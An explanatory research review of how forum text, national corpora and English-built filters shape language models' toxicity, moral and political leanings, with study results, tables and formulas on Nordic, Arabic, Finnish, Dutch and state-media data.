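The closest thing to a test of forum text in the Nordic languages is *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022), which examines hostility towards women and men. Touileb and Nozza wrote 750 unfinished sentences in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, such as "The women dream of being", and collected the most likely next words from nine models. The HONEST score is the share of these words that appear in a dictionary of offensive terms, so a score of 0.03 means that about one word in 33 was offensive.

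They also scored the completed sentences with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, after translating the Danish and Norwegian ones into English. They translated the Swedish sentences too, so that the scores would be comparable. Forums are among the listed training sources for two of the models, DanishBERT and SwedishBERT.

| Model | Lists forums as a source | HONEST score, top 20 words | Toxic sentences (%) |
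|---|---|---|---|
| DanishBERT | Yes | 0.0336 | 3.97 |
| SwedishBERT | Yes | 0.0312 | 2.72 |
| SwedishMegatron | No | 0.0291 | 2.73 |
| NorBERT | No | 0.0258 | 3.97 |
| NB-BERT Large | No | 0.0244 | 3.65 |
| NorBERT2 | No | 0.0159 | 3.60 |
| NB-BERT | No | 0.0069 | 2.45 |
| SwedishBERT2 | No | 0.0051 | 1.15 |
| DanishRoBERTa | No | 0.0012 | 2.34 |

Touileb and Nozza saw no effect of the training data on harmfulness, because models trained only on Wikipedia and news were no less harmful than those trained on more problematic text. The clearest example is NorBERT, which was trained only on newspapers and Wikipedia but ties with DanishBERT for the most toxic sentences.

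The HONEST scores weakly suggest the opposite. The two models with forum text have the two highest scores, even when only the top one, five or ten words count. But SwedishBERT ranks only sixth of nine for toxic sentences, so the pattern depends on the measure. The last two models in the table often produced punctuation instead of words, which makes their HONEST scores look better than they should. The dictionary also has errors because its makers translated it automatically from Italian.

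The comparison covers only nine models, which differ in language, design and training text, so it can neither establish an effect of forums nor rule one out. Some of the models without listed forums were also trained on Common Crawl, which includes forum pages. The clearest result is that all nine models produced more toxic sentences about women than about men, whether or not their listed training data included forums. Even if forum text did make models produce more hostile text about women, that wouldn't show that it changed the views they express on taxes or immigration.

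### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured a political shift in a model caused by text from a non-English forum. The Nordic corpora contain forum text, and the Reddit experiment shows that partisan forum text can shift a model's political leaning, but nobody seems to have tested for both the presence and the effect of text from the same forum.

The Nordic figures are also a poor guide to other countries. Japanese, Korean and Turkish have much more web text than Danish or Finnish, so one site is less likely to dominate. Japan's 5channel, South Korea's DC Inside and Turkey's Ekşi Sözlük are all large sites where people rarely write under their own names. Counting their pages in FineWeb-2, as Li and colleagues did for state media, would show how much of the text they supply.

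The effect of forum text on a model would be easiest to test in Swedish, because large amounts of such text are already available. Researchers could continue pretraining three copies of one open model, one on Flashback's Society section, one on an equal amount of text from Familjeliv, and one on newspaper articles. They would ask each copy the same political questions in Swedish before and after this training. A fourth copy, trained on Flashback threads about computers or sport, would help separate the effect of the forum's political opinions from the effect of its tone.

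## Do national corpora shape moral judgements too?

A model could also learn what people in a country consider right and wrong from the advice columns, sermons and family arguments on that country's web. Models do answer moral questions differently in different languages. But these differences rarely match the differences between speakers of those languages, so it is hard to attribute them to national corpora.

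### How researchers measure moral judgements

Researchers measure a model's moral disposition mainly by asking it to agree or disagree with moral statements, rate acts, choose between two harms, or answer a survey about values.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a common set of statements covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each foundation has six items and a score from 6 to 36 (*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, 2026). In a sample of 1,282 Norwegians, loyalty, authority and purity scored five to seven points lower than care and fairness.

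Most studies measure values with the World Values Survey, which is based on interviews with people in about 120 countries. Researchers use ten of its questions to place each country on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values.

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) measured how language models rate acts morally. They put verbs with a clear moral meaning into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction along which the model's internal representations of these questions differ most. A sentence's position along that direction is its score, where -1 is very bad and 1 is very good. The table shows how models trained on a single language and the multilingual model XLM-R scored one threat in two languages.

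| Sentence | One-language model | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll strangle you!" | -0.58 | -0.62 |
| "Ich erwürg dich!" | -0.41 | 0.90 |

XLM-R rates the threat as very good in German, which no German moral norm can explain. The model apparently misinterpreted the German verb for strangling, since it gave high scores to many sentences containing it. It also rated "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". A gap between languages can therefore come from a vocabulary mistake, and researchers need to compare the model's scores with human answers before they call the gap cultural.

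### What does Arabic training text contain?

The studies that look most directly at non-English training text concern Arabic. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, places and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. They also took 250 sentences from Arabic tweets in which only an Arab name makes sense, such as a post about the writer's Arab cooking, and removed the name. For each sentence, they calculated how often a model gives a Western name *b* a higher probability than an Arab name *a*:

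$$\text{CBS}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[P(b_j)>P(a_i)\right]$$

Here *N* and *M* are the numbers of Arab and Western names. A model that took the context into account would score near zero, but most of the 16 models scored between 40% and 60%. Even models trained only on Arabic scored in that range, although most multilingual models scored higher.

To find out why, the team trained simple models on six Arabic corpora. These models predict each word by counting which words followed the previous three, so their scores closely reflect the text. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centric corpus, followed by international news and the web crawl, while local news and tweets were the least. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and Naous and colleagues suggest that much of the web text may be machine-translated from languages such as English.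 An Arabic corpus can therefore contain much text that doesn't describe Arab life.

A follow-up study, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), shows that the amount of text is only part of the explanation. It asked models to pick out names from matching Arabic and English passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western place names but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English the gap almost disappeared, with 99.9% of Western and 98.6% of Arab place names found.

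Naous and Xu then counted the names in mC4. Models did badly on very rare names, as expected, but also on Arab names that appeared more than a million times. Many of these are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", and the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for weight. Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning, so some of the models' apparent preference for Western culture comes from confusing Arab names with ordinary words.

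These studies measure cultural knowledge more than moral judgement. Their closest example to a moral judgement is a model suggesting an alcoholic drink after a sentence about Islamic prayer. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) also measures mainly cultural knowledge. It traces the food and clothing that the open model OLMo-7B associates with 110 cultures to the model's pretraining data. The model had memorised more items for cultures that appear often in the data, and none for some rare ones.

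In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) varied the training text itself. They trained 40 small models from scratch, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and measured where 1,000 English concepts fell between 50 pairs of opposites, such as "individual" and "collective". Bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. This held whether the models were matched by amount of English training text or by length of training.

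A second language can therefore change how a model represents ideas in English. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not ask the models moral questions, and the change could come from the language's grammar and vocabulary rather than its writers' views. Training models on English text translated into the second language would help separate these explanations.

### Models made for one language or country

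If national corpora taught different morals, models trained on different languages should disagree about moral questions. Hämmerl and colleagues compared single-language models in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German, and found that they mostly agreed. The other four models' ratings correlated with the English model's at between 0.86 and 0.92. But the test phrases were not chosen to reveal cultural differences, and the team had further trained every model on versions of the same English dataset, which may have made them more alike.

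Multilingual training brought some languages closer to English. The correlation between German and English ratings was 0.89 for the separate models and 0.95 within XLM-R. For Chinese it rose from 0.91 to 0.94, but for Arabic it stayed at 0.86 and for Czech it fell slightly. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, neither the separate models nor XLM-R reproduced the average pattern of human answers from any country. The human samples were mostly educated and left-leaning, so they are an imperfect standard.

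*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent test, comparing six models built in India for Indian users with six global models. When questioned in English, every Indian model was farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was. The researchers also asked the models 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Three Indian models leaned significantly towards American answers and none towards Indian ones. Asking in Hindi made little difference.

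A model's answers can be closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion and still be far from what Americans think. In the survey, 30% of Indians and 4% of Americans called military rule a very good way to govern, while 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans called it very bad. The Indian model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

At least four of the six Indian models are adaptations of global ones, so the study mainly shows that adding Indian text late in training has little effect on a model's values. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, particularly for pretraining. A model trained mostly on Indian text from the start might behave differently.

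### Changing only the language of the question

The largest test of dilemmas is *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). The team asked 19 models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They used 460 scenarios in 107 languages, with the two groups in both orders. They compared the answers with about 40 million human choices from an earlier online experiment, the Moral Machine, on six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. The misalignment score is

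$$\text{MIS}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(h_i-m_i)^2}$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>i</sub>* are how often people and the model follow preference *i*. A score of zero is a perfect match, and the maximum is about 2.45.

Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, where lower is closer. English-speaking norms evidently don't dominate every kind of moral answer, since English should then have had one of the best scores. For most models, the score didn't correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers, though the amount of web text in each language would have been a better measure.

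Llama gave similar answers in languages that had little in common culturally. English, Finnish and Chinese formed one group, and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur another. The differences between languages that Amayuelas and colleagues measured also corresponded poorly to supposed civilisations, such as Western and Islamic. Across 330 ways of making the comparison, the median agreement was 0.03, where zero is chance and one is a perfect match.

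In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They measured how far a model's answers were from those of people interviewed in each language, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another version, they asked the model to predict how a person from a given country would answer.

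| Model | Asked in English | Asked in the people's language | Asked to predict their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.283 |

No model could reach zero on every question, because a single answer can't match a divided public. The last column uses countries instead of whole language groups, which changes the English baseline by less than 0.01. Changing the language moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language.

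Studies of moral dilemmas give similar results. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' decisions and native speakers' moral values. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found significant differences between English and other languages, and concluded that models don't simply impose English norms. That conclusion may be right, but the differences aren't evidence that models match local norms.

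In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues wrote 86,400 test items in six languages about 12 Chinese social values. They also found that answers to the same dilemma varied with the language. Their framework has the same three levels (national, societal and personal) as the Communist Party's list of 12 "core socialist values", so the test may be partly political. The language of the question can also change the language in which a model reasons, and *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most tests don't separate the effects of the two.

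### Why are many answers closer to English-speaking publics?

Models' answers to value surveys lean fairly consistently towards those of Western publics, unlike their answers to trolley problems. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found mostly secular-rational and self-expression answers in every language tested, except that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik and Xu, 2025) found that models match the United States better than China, wherever their developers are based.

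The simplest explanation is the amount of English text. Even if a developer evens out the languages' shares with an α of 0.3, the model still trains on about 3.5 times as much English as Arabic. Because the languages share parameters, values learned from English can shape answers in Arabic. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) offers some support, finding that the heavily multilingual BLOOM was the least similar of five models to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. However, BLOOM also differs from the other models in many ways besides its languages.

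If this explanation is right, most national corpora are too small a share of the training data to carry their moral norms into a model's answers. But the Arabic-only models also favoured Western names, so removing the other languages isn't enough when the national text contains so much Western material. Better command of a language doesn't reliably help either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that more capable models matched local values better in Portuguese but not consistently in other languages.

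The predictions in Wedgwood and colleagues' test also suggest that models encode more information about local values than their ordinary answers reveal. This information may come from English writing about the countries, or even from published survey results. Either way, a lack of information can't fully explain the models' answers when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

Post-training may set that default. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their developers' countries, with no significant change between English and Chinese prompts, and suggests that post-training is the likelier cause. This result conflicts with that of Sukiennik and Xu, who used a different questionnaire. In *Value Drifts* (2025), post-training moved one model from a neutral stance on immigration to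 a supportive one. Pretraining still supplies the underlying moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models already represent all five moral foundations separately, and that post-training modifies these existing representations.

### Do the scores measure values at all?

Critics object that a model's survey answers depend too much on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional images and stories unrelated to the moral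 question, which shifted judgements by 30% or more in some cases.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this noise with the differences between 12 models:

$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the standard deviations of a model's answers across repeated runs and across rewordings of the prompt. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The noise from reruns and rewordings was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, about the distance between some countries.

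Even so, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its self-expression half. Their ratio measures differences between models, so a lean that all models share doesn't count as signal. The ratio shows that researchers can't rank individual models precisely, but the models could still share a Western lean.

Good design also reduces the problem. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over as many as 24 orders of the answer options. When Jin and colleagues reworded their dilemmas, at least four of five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases. The general lean is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between languages are not. A change of format can cause shifts about as large as those Wedgwood and colleagues found.

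### How does this compare with the political evidence?

The evidence that national corpora shape moral judgements is much weaker than the evidence that they shape political valence. On politics, researchers have found Chinese state wording in a training corpus and changed a model's answers by training on it, and multilingual tests show the predicted link with press freedom. None of these studies trained a model on one country's text and then measured how its moral answers changed, and multilingual tests mostly fail to find the expected match between a model's moral judgements in a language and those of that language's speakers.

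Moral views may also pass into a model less easily than political content. A government praises its own institutions in fixed phrases, and few foreigners write about those institutions. Views on alcohol, abortion or obedience to parents are spread across many kinds of text and vary within every country. English-language writers also discuss these subjects constantly, so training data probably contains far more outside text to offset a national corpus on moral questions than on the country's own politics.

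## Do filters made for English work on other languages?

Developers usually filter web text for obscenity, insults and bad prose before training a model on it, and researchers designed most of the filters for English. A June 2023 audit gave an early look at what can remain in Dutch text. According to Utrecht Data School's *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT*, Joris Veerbeek of the Data School and Eva Hofman of the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer investigated which Dutch sources developers use to train chatbots by ranking the Dutch websites in mC4, Google's multilingual web corpus.

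Techzine's *ChatGPT based on illegal sites, private data and piracy* reports that the largest source was Docplayer, with 3.6% of the corpus, while Tripadvisor's Dutch site made up 1.9% and the courts' database of rulings 1.2%. Docplayer copies documents from all over the web, including CVs, tax returns and files from data breaches. The audit also found the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, a conspiracy site and an anti-Islamic blog in the corpus.

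In a set of parliamentary questions, *het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen*, Van Raan (2023) quotes the article's comparison, which places Stormfront among the 200 largest sources, one place below the news site of the broadcaster RTL. Neither the questions nor Techzine's report gives a percentage for any of the extremist sites, but the site in eleventh place had 0.3%, so Stormfront's share was probably smaller. The newspaper NRC alone reportedly supplied 594,000 articles.

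In his questions, Van Raan treats the mC4 ranking as a list of ChatGPT's training sources, but the link to OpenAI was an inference, based on OpenAI not having disclosed its training data and few other multilingual corpora existing. Weerwind (2023) replied for the government in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen* that it could not verify the findings. As Öhman and colleagues note, OpenAI made its own filtered version of Common Crawl for GPT-3, so mC4 could only serve as a stand-in. Veerbeek and Hofman also concluded that OpenAI's quality filter works rather poorly on Dutch. Docplayer's first place in mC4 is weak evidence for that, because mC4 never went through OpenAI's filter.

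Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on a newer corpus. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb-2 for state media but not for extremist sites, although their method would work just as well with a list of those. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which presents a Dutch-centred training corpus, criticises existing collections for often leaving the origin of their text unclear. Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed text, has roughly 8 billion Dutch tokens, but most come from material about 140 years old.

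### Flagged-word lists

The simplest filter drops a document if it contains words from a list. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Clean Dutch mC4* describes a version of the Dutch text that excludes documents containing words on Dutch and English lists of obscenities. Such a list can catch pornography, but it lets through a Stormfront essay that avoids swearing, or a private document such as a tax return.

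The Nordic Pile's weighted list is more forgiving, because it allows a few flagged words. As a formula, the rule is

$$n<4,\qquad u<3,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k<\frac{N}{100}$$

where a document of *N* words contains *n* flagged words, *u* of them different, with weights *w<sub>k</sub>* of at most 1.

For example, a 150-word post about a bus strike might contain two swear words, weighted 0.9 and 0.8. It has few enough flagged words to pass, but the filter drops it because their weights add up to 1.7, and the limit for its length is 1.5. If the post had another 50 words without swearing, the limit would be 2.0 and it would pass.

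In documents longer than 300 words, the weights have no effect, and a mild curse counts as much as the worst slur. A document may have at most three flagged words, so the sum of their weights can never exceed 3, and only the counts can make it fail.

Öhman and colleagues applied this rule to text from Common Crawl and to a collection of translated sentences, but not to forum archives, so most forum text in the Nordic Pile was never checked for offensive words. The filter could remove a crawled copy of a Flashback thread while the same thread stayed in the corpus through the forum's archive.

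A word list made for one language can fail in another because words with different meanings share a spelling. An English list that contains "slut" will flag the ordinary Swedish word for "end". The problem is worse in German, where "die", a form of "the", is one of the most common words. An English tool that treats "die" as violent or profane would flag nearly every German document, and under the Nordic rule four uses would be enough to remove a document.

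Grammar causes the opposite error. Finnish words take endings that give each one many forms, so a list with only the dictionary form of an insult will miss most of its uses unless the builders also reduce each word to its stem.

### A toxicity classifier for Finnish

A toxicity classifier scores a document as a whole, so it can treat a quoted slur differently from an insult. Researchers build one by training a language model to predict whether people labelled a comment as toxic or harmless. Few languages have enough labelled comments. For FinGPT, Luukkonen and colleagues used a classifier trained on a machine-translated Finnish version of a well-known English set of labelled comments.

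Translating English comments gives the classifier plenty of examples, but they show how English speakers insult each other. A Finnish slur with no English counterpart will rarely appear in them, and a translation program may soften slang or turn it into something no Finn would write. The classifier could do worse on real Finnish insults than on translated ones.

Luukkonen and colleagues also used a filter for non-standard Finnish. The table shows how much text each filter removed.

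| Source | Removed as non-standard Finnish (%) | Removed as toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Fi, the team's own extraction from Common Crawl | 15–20 | 23 |
| The other two web crawls | 15–20 | 1–5 |
| Social media, including Suomi24 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| News, old books and Wikipedia | Not applied | Not applied |

CC-Fi probably lost so much because it was the only web source not already filtered for obscenity. The corpus kept 79.6 billion characters of CC-Fi. If the 23% refers to characters, the classifier removed about 24 billion, more than the whole cleaned archive of the Suomi24 forum, which lost at most 5%. Most of what the filter removed from CC-Fi was therefore probably pornography and similar material, and only a small part was arguments between Finns.

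The team then tested how often the finished models write toxic text without a prompt. They gave each model only the marker that signals the start of a new text and ran the classifier on what it wrote. For comparison, they tested two Finnish models by another developer, Hatanpää, who had not filtered the training text for toxicity.

| Model | Toxic (%) | Obscene (%) | Identity attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
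| Hatanpää, small | 5.38 | 2.13 | 0.149 |
| Hatanpää, XL | 5.24 | 2.06 | 0.185 |
| FinGPT, small | 1.66 | 0.44 | 0.039 |
| FinGPT, XL | 2.21 | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| FinGPT, 13 billion parameters | 2.37 | 0.64 | 0.065 |

All the FinGPT models produced less than half as much toxic text as the earlier models, but about 2% of their output was still toxic. The filter is a likely cause of the drop, but the two teams also trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. FinGPT's training data includes many books and newspaper pages, which would make its output politer even without a filter. Size also has an effect, since toxicity rose steadily from the smallest FinGPT model to the largest, although all were trained on the same data. A clean test would compare two identical models, one trained on the filtered corpus and the other on the unfiltered version.

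Another weakness of the measurement is that the same classifier removed toxic text from the training data and judged the output, so any insult it misses would go uncounted in both. The team checked a small sample of its labels by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

Polite text can also express an attitude. Luukkonen and colleagues had the largest FinGPT model complete sentences about people in various jobs by supplying a name. The names broadly matched the real gender split but exaggerated men's share of some professions. Women made up 60% of Finland's senior physicians in official statistics, but 91% of the names the model gave senior physicians were male. No toxicity filter would remove the text behind this, which may simply be decades of articles written when most senior doctors were men.

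### Where to set the threshold

*Apertus* describes toxicity classifiers built for nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. A multilingual model turns each document into a list of numbers, and a small network trained for that language uses them to score how likely the document is to be toxic. The filter removes the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

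Removing a fixed share of documents avoids having to decide what score counts as toxic in Polish or Dutch, but it assumes that every language has about the same proportion of toxic text. The Finnish results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If 23% of a crawl is toxic, a 5% cut leaves more than three quarters of the toxic documents in place. In a source where only 1% is toxic, the same cut removes four harmless documents for every toxic one, even if the classifier ranks documents perfectly.

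For most of the world, which languages have a toxicity classifier matters more than where the cut-off is set. *Apertus* describes no such classifier for Russian, Arabic or Turkish, all of which have plenty of web text, or for any of the smaller languages in FineWeb-2. The training examples also affect what the Chinese classifier detects. Its developers added comments labelled for sexual toxicity, which should help it recognise sexist abuse but not official praise of a leader.

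### What quality filters favour

A quality filter estimates how closely a document resembles text that the builders consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Its positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a set of web pages selected through links on Reddit. Its negative examples were 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. The filter learns a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for each word or short phrase, then combines the weights into a score:

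$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* measures how often phrase *i* occurs in the document, and *b* is a constant. Phrases typical of encyclopedias and books raise the score, while phrases more common on random web pages lower it. The score does not depend on whether the document's statements are true.

The researchers used the filter to score articles from American school newspapers. According to the summary of the findings in *Language Models* (2023), such filters favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups, and their scores don't match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or winning a Pulitzer Prize. The people who wrote the reference text aren't typical of the population either. According to figures cited in Van Raan's questions, men write 90% of the text on Wikipedia and make up 74% of Reddit's users.

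Applying the same method to another language requires good reference text in that language. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that a reference collection is unlikely to contain examples of everything worth keeping. In a small language, the collection may also come largely from one publisher. If a builder of a Turkmen corpus used edited news as the reference text, much of it would come from state-funded outlets, and the filter would favor pages written in a similar style.

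The Finnish team's filter for non-standard text works by a different method, perplexity. The team trained a simple model on Finnish prose that they knew to be good, and measured how well it predicted each line of the corpus:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid \text{the words before it})\right)$$

Predictable lines have a low perplexity. The filter removed lines with a perplexity above 100,000, meaning the model gave each word an average probability of less than one in 100,000. This limit is lenient, and social media lost only 2–5% of its text. Informal Finnish evidently resembles standard Finnish enough to pass, so a quality filter doesn't have to remove most of what ordinary people write, though a stricter limit would remove more.

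Newer filters tend to be much stricter. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) says that FineWeb-2 relies only on simple rules, such as limits on repeated lines. It argues that such rules can't assess what a text means, and uses language models to rate documents instead. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) trained quality classifiers for 20 languages to prefer structured text that is rich in knowledge. Its conference version reports that a one-billion-parameter model matched the baseline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

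This is strong evidence that quality filters can work outside English, at least for teaching a model facts. But the reported exam score doesn't measure whether the selected pages express a narrower range of opinion than the rejected ones. For example, a classifier of this kind would probably rate many Baidu Baike pages highly despite the censorship, because the site is structured and full of information.

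The smallest languages may not have enough text for filters that keep only a small share of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. Those 600,000 tokens are about as much text as a few novels, and keeping only the best 15% would leave 90,000 to train on. The text in such languages is also noisier to begin with.

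### Why state news passes

All these filters screen for rudeness or poor writing, and state news rarely has either. A government agency's report on a leader's visit has complete sentences, a normal number of common words and no swearing. An angry post by someone who lost a job after criticising that leader may fail all three kinds of filter. The state media articles that Li and colleagues found had all passed the filters of the FineWeb corpora.

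Luukkonen and colleagues went further and exempted news from both the toxicity filter and the perplexity filter. This was a reasonable way to save computing time in Finland, since the news archives came from an editorially independent broadcaster and the national news agency. A team in Belarus or Turkey that copied the rule would exempt outlets whose coverage the government controls.

Filters can even raise state media's share of a corpus. If state media makes up a share *s* of the pages, and a filter keeps a fraction *k*<sub>state</sub> of those pages and *k*<sub>other</sub> of the rest, the new share is

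$$s'=\frac{s\,k_{\text{state}}}{s\,k_{\text{state}}+(1-s)\,k_{\text{other}}}$$

Together, both Finnish filters would leave roughly 64% of a crawl like CC-Fi. If a raw crawl were 5% state media, and the filters kept all of it but only 64% of everything else, state media's share would rise to 7.6%. A strict quality filter could have a much larger effect. State media supplies 3.4% of the Turkish pages in FineWeb-2. If a developer kept only the best-scoring 15% of those pages, including every state media page, the share would be almost 23%.

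That is an upper limit, because some state media pages are only programme listings or short captions and would score badly. Commercial newspapers would also score well, so state media's share of the news might hardly change. No published study seems to have compared that share before and after filtering. Anyone with the raw crawls could make the comparison using the same list of addresses.

Toxicity filters may affect political balance more directly when censorship has pushed criticism off news sites and onto forums and social media. Critics there write informally and sometimes angrily, while government supporters can also write in newspapers. Removing rude text would then remove more criticism than praise, even though the filter applies the same rule to both sides. Researchers could test this by labelling a sample of removed documents for their stance towards the government.

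### Can toxic text be useful?

Filtering toxic text also has a cost, because a model that has rarely seen insults may be worse at recognising them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. (This is a different group from the one that counted state media.)

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts must share them. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that represents concept *i*, its entanglement with the other concepts is

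$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that the model represents two concepts in almost the same direction, so suppressing one disturbs the other. In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept's entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open English model with about a billion parameters. Every version had the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising its share of the training text in steps from 0% to 25% across versions. They trained each version twice.

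Models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. The team trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic sentences from the activity of each part of the network. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. But they were especially accurate for a few parts of the network, and the team used the best parts for the next step.

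That step was activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan posts produced more toxic text. With steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text increased, then rose again at the highest shares. A moderate amount of toxic training text made the steered model less toxic than one trained on clean text alone. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that 25% 4chan text is far too much and that they tested it only to make sure they found the best amount.

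The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, which may explain some of their general improvement. But more text alone would not obviously make toxicity easier to suppress, and the toy experiment supports the proposed explanation.

In other languages, the benefit depends on whether developers can correct the model. Li, Chen and colleagues needed thousands of human-labelled English sentences to find the toxic direction. A Finnish team would have to label its own or rely on translations again. If a developer keeps the toxic text but lacks the data to correct the model in that language, users get the more toxic version. Developers who release a base model for others to adapt face the same problem, because they can't know whether anyone will correct it.

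The experiment also measured only toxicity. Adding state-written news might similarly give a model a clearer internal representation of official language, which developers could then suppress. But the training experiments so far have measured how such text changes a model's answers, not how easily later training reverses the change. Researchers could test this by giving the same correction to the original Llama model and the copies that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news, then comparing how favourable their answers about China remain.

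## How can corpus builders limit state and partisan text?

Filters for toxic or badly written text let state news through, so corpus builders who want less of it have to target it directly. The table compares five ways to do this. Nobody seems to have tested any of them by training the same model with and without the method and comparing the answers to political questions.

| Strategy | How it works | Main cost | What researchers have tested |
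|---|---|---|---|
| Block listed outlets | Drop every page from the web domains on a list | The outlets' harmless text goes too | Page counts only |
| Remove known scripts | Drop documents that share wording with state-written articles | Needs a collection of scripts, and catches critics who quote them | Political answers, but only indirectly |
| Reweight sources | Show the model some text less often and other text more often | The favoured text repeats | Language skills |
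| Add licensed or public archives | Dilute or replace web text with chosen sources | Money, negotiation and a narrow range of writing | Language skills |
| Label sources | Put each document's web address or country in front of its text | State text stays in, and labels can mislead | Speed of learning and questions about particular places |

### What would a block list remove?

A builder could use Li and colleagues' list of state media domains to drop every page from a controlled outlet. The table shows the effect on FineWeb-2, calculated from the audit's figures.

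| Language | Pages removed (% of all pages) | Number of pages removed | State media left (% of remaining pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4 | 17,000 | 8.2 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 6.7 | 39,000 | 0.3 |
| Turkmen | 5.2 | 12,000 | 3.3 |
| Belarusian | 4.7 | 98,000 | 3.3 |
| Maltese | 4.5 | 22,000 | under 0.1 |
| Chinese | 0.1 | about 1 million | under 0.1 |

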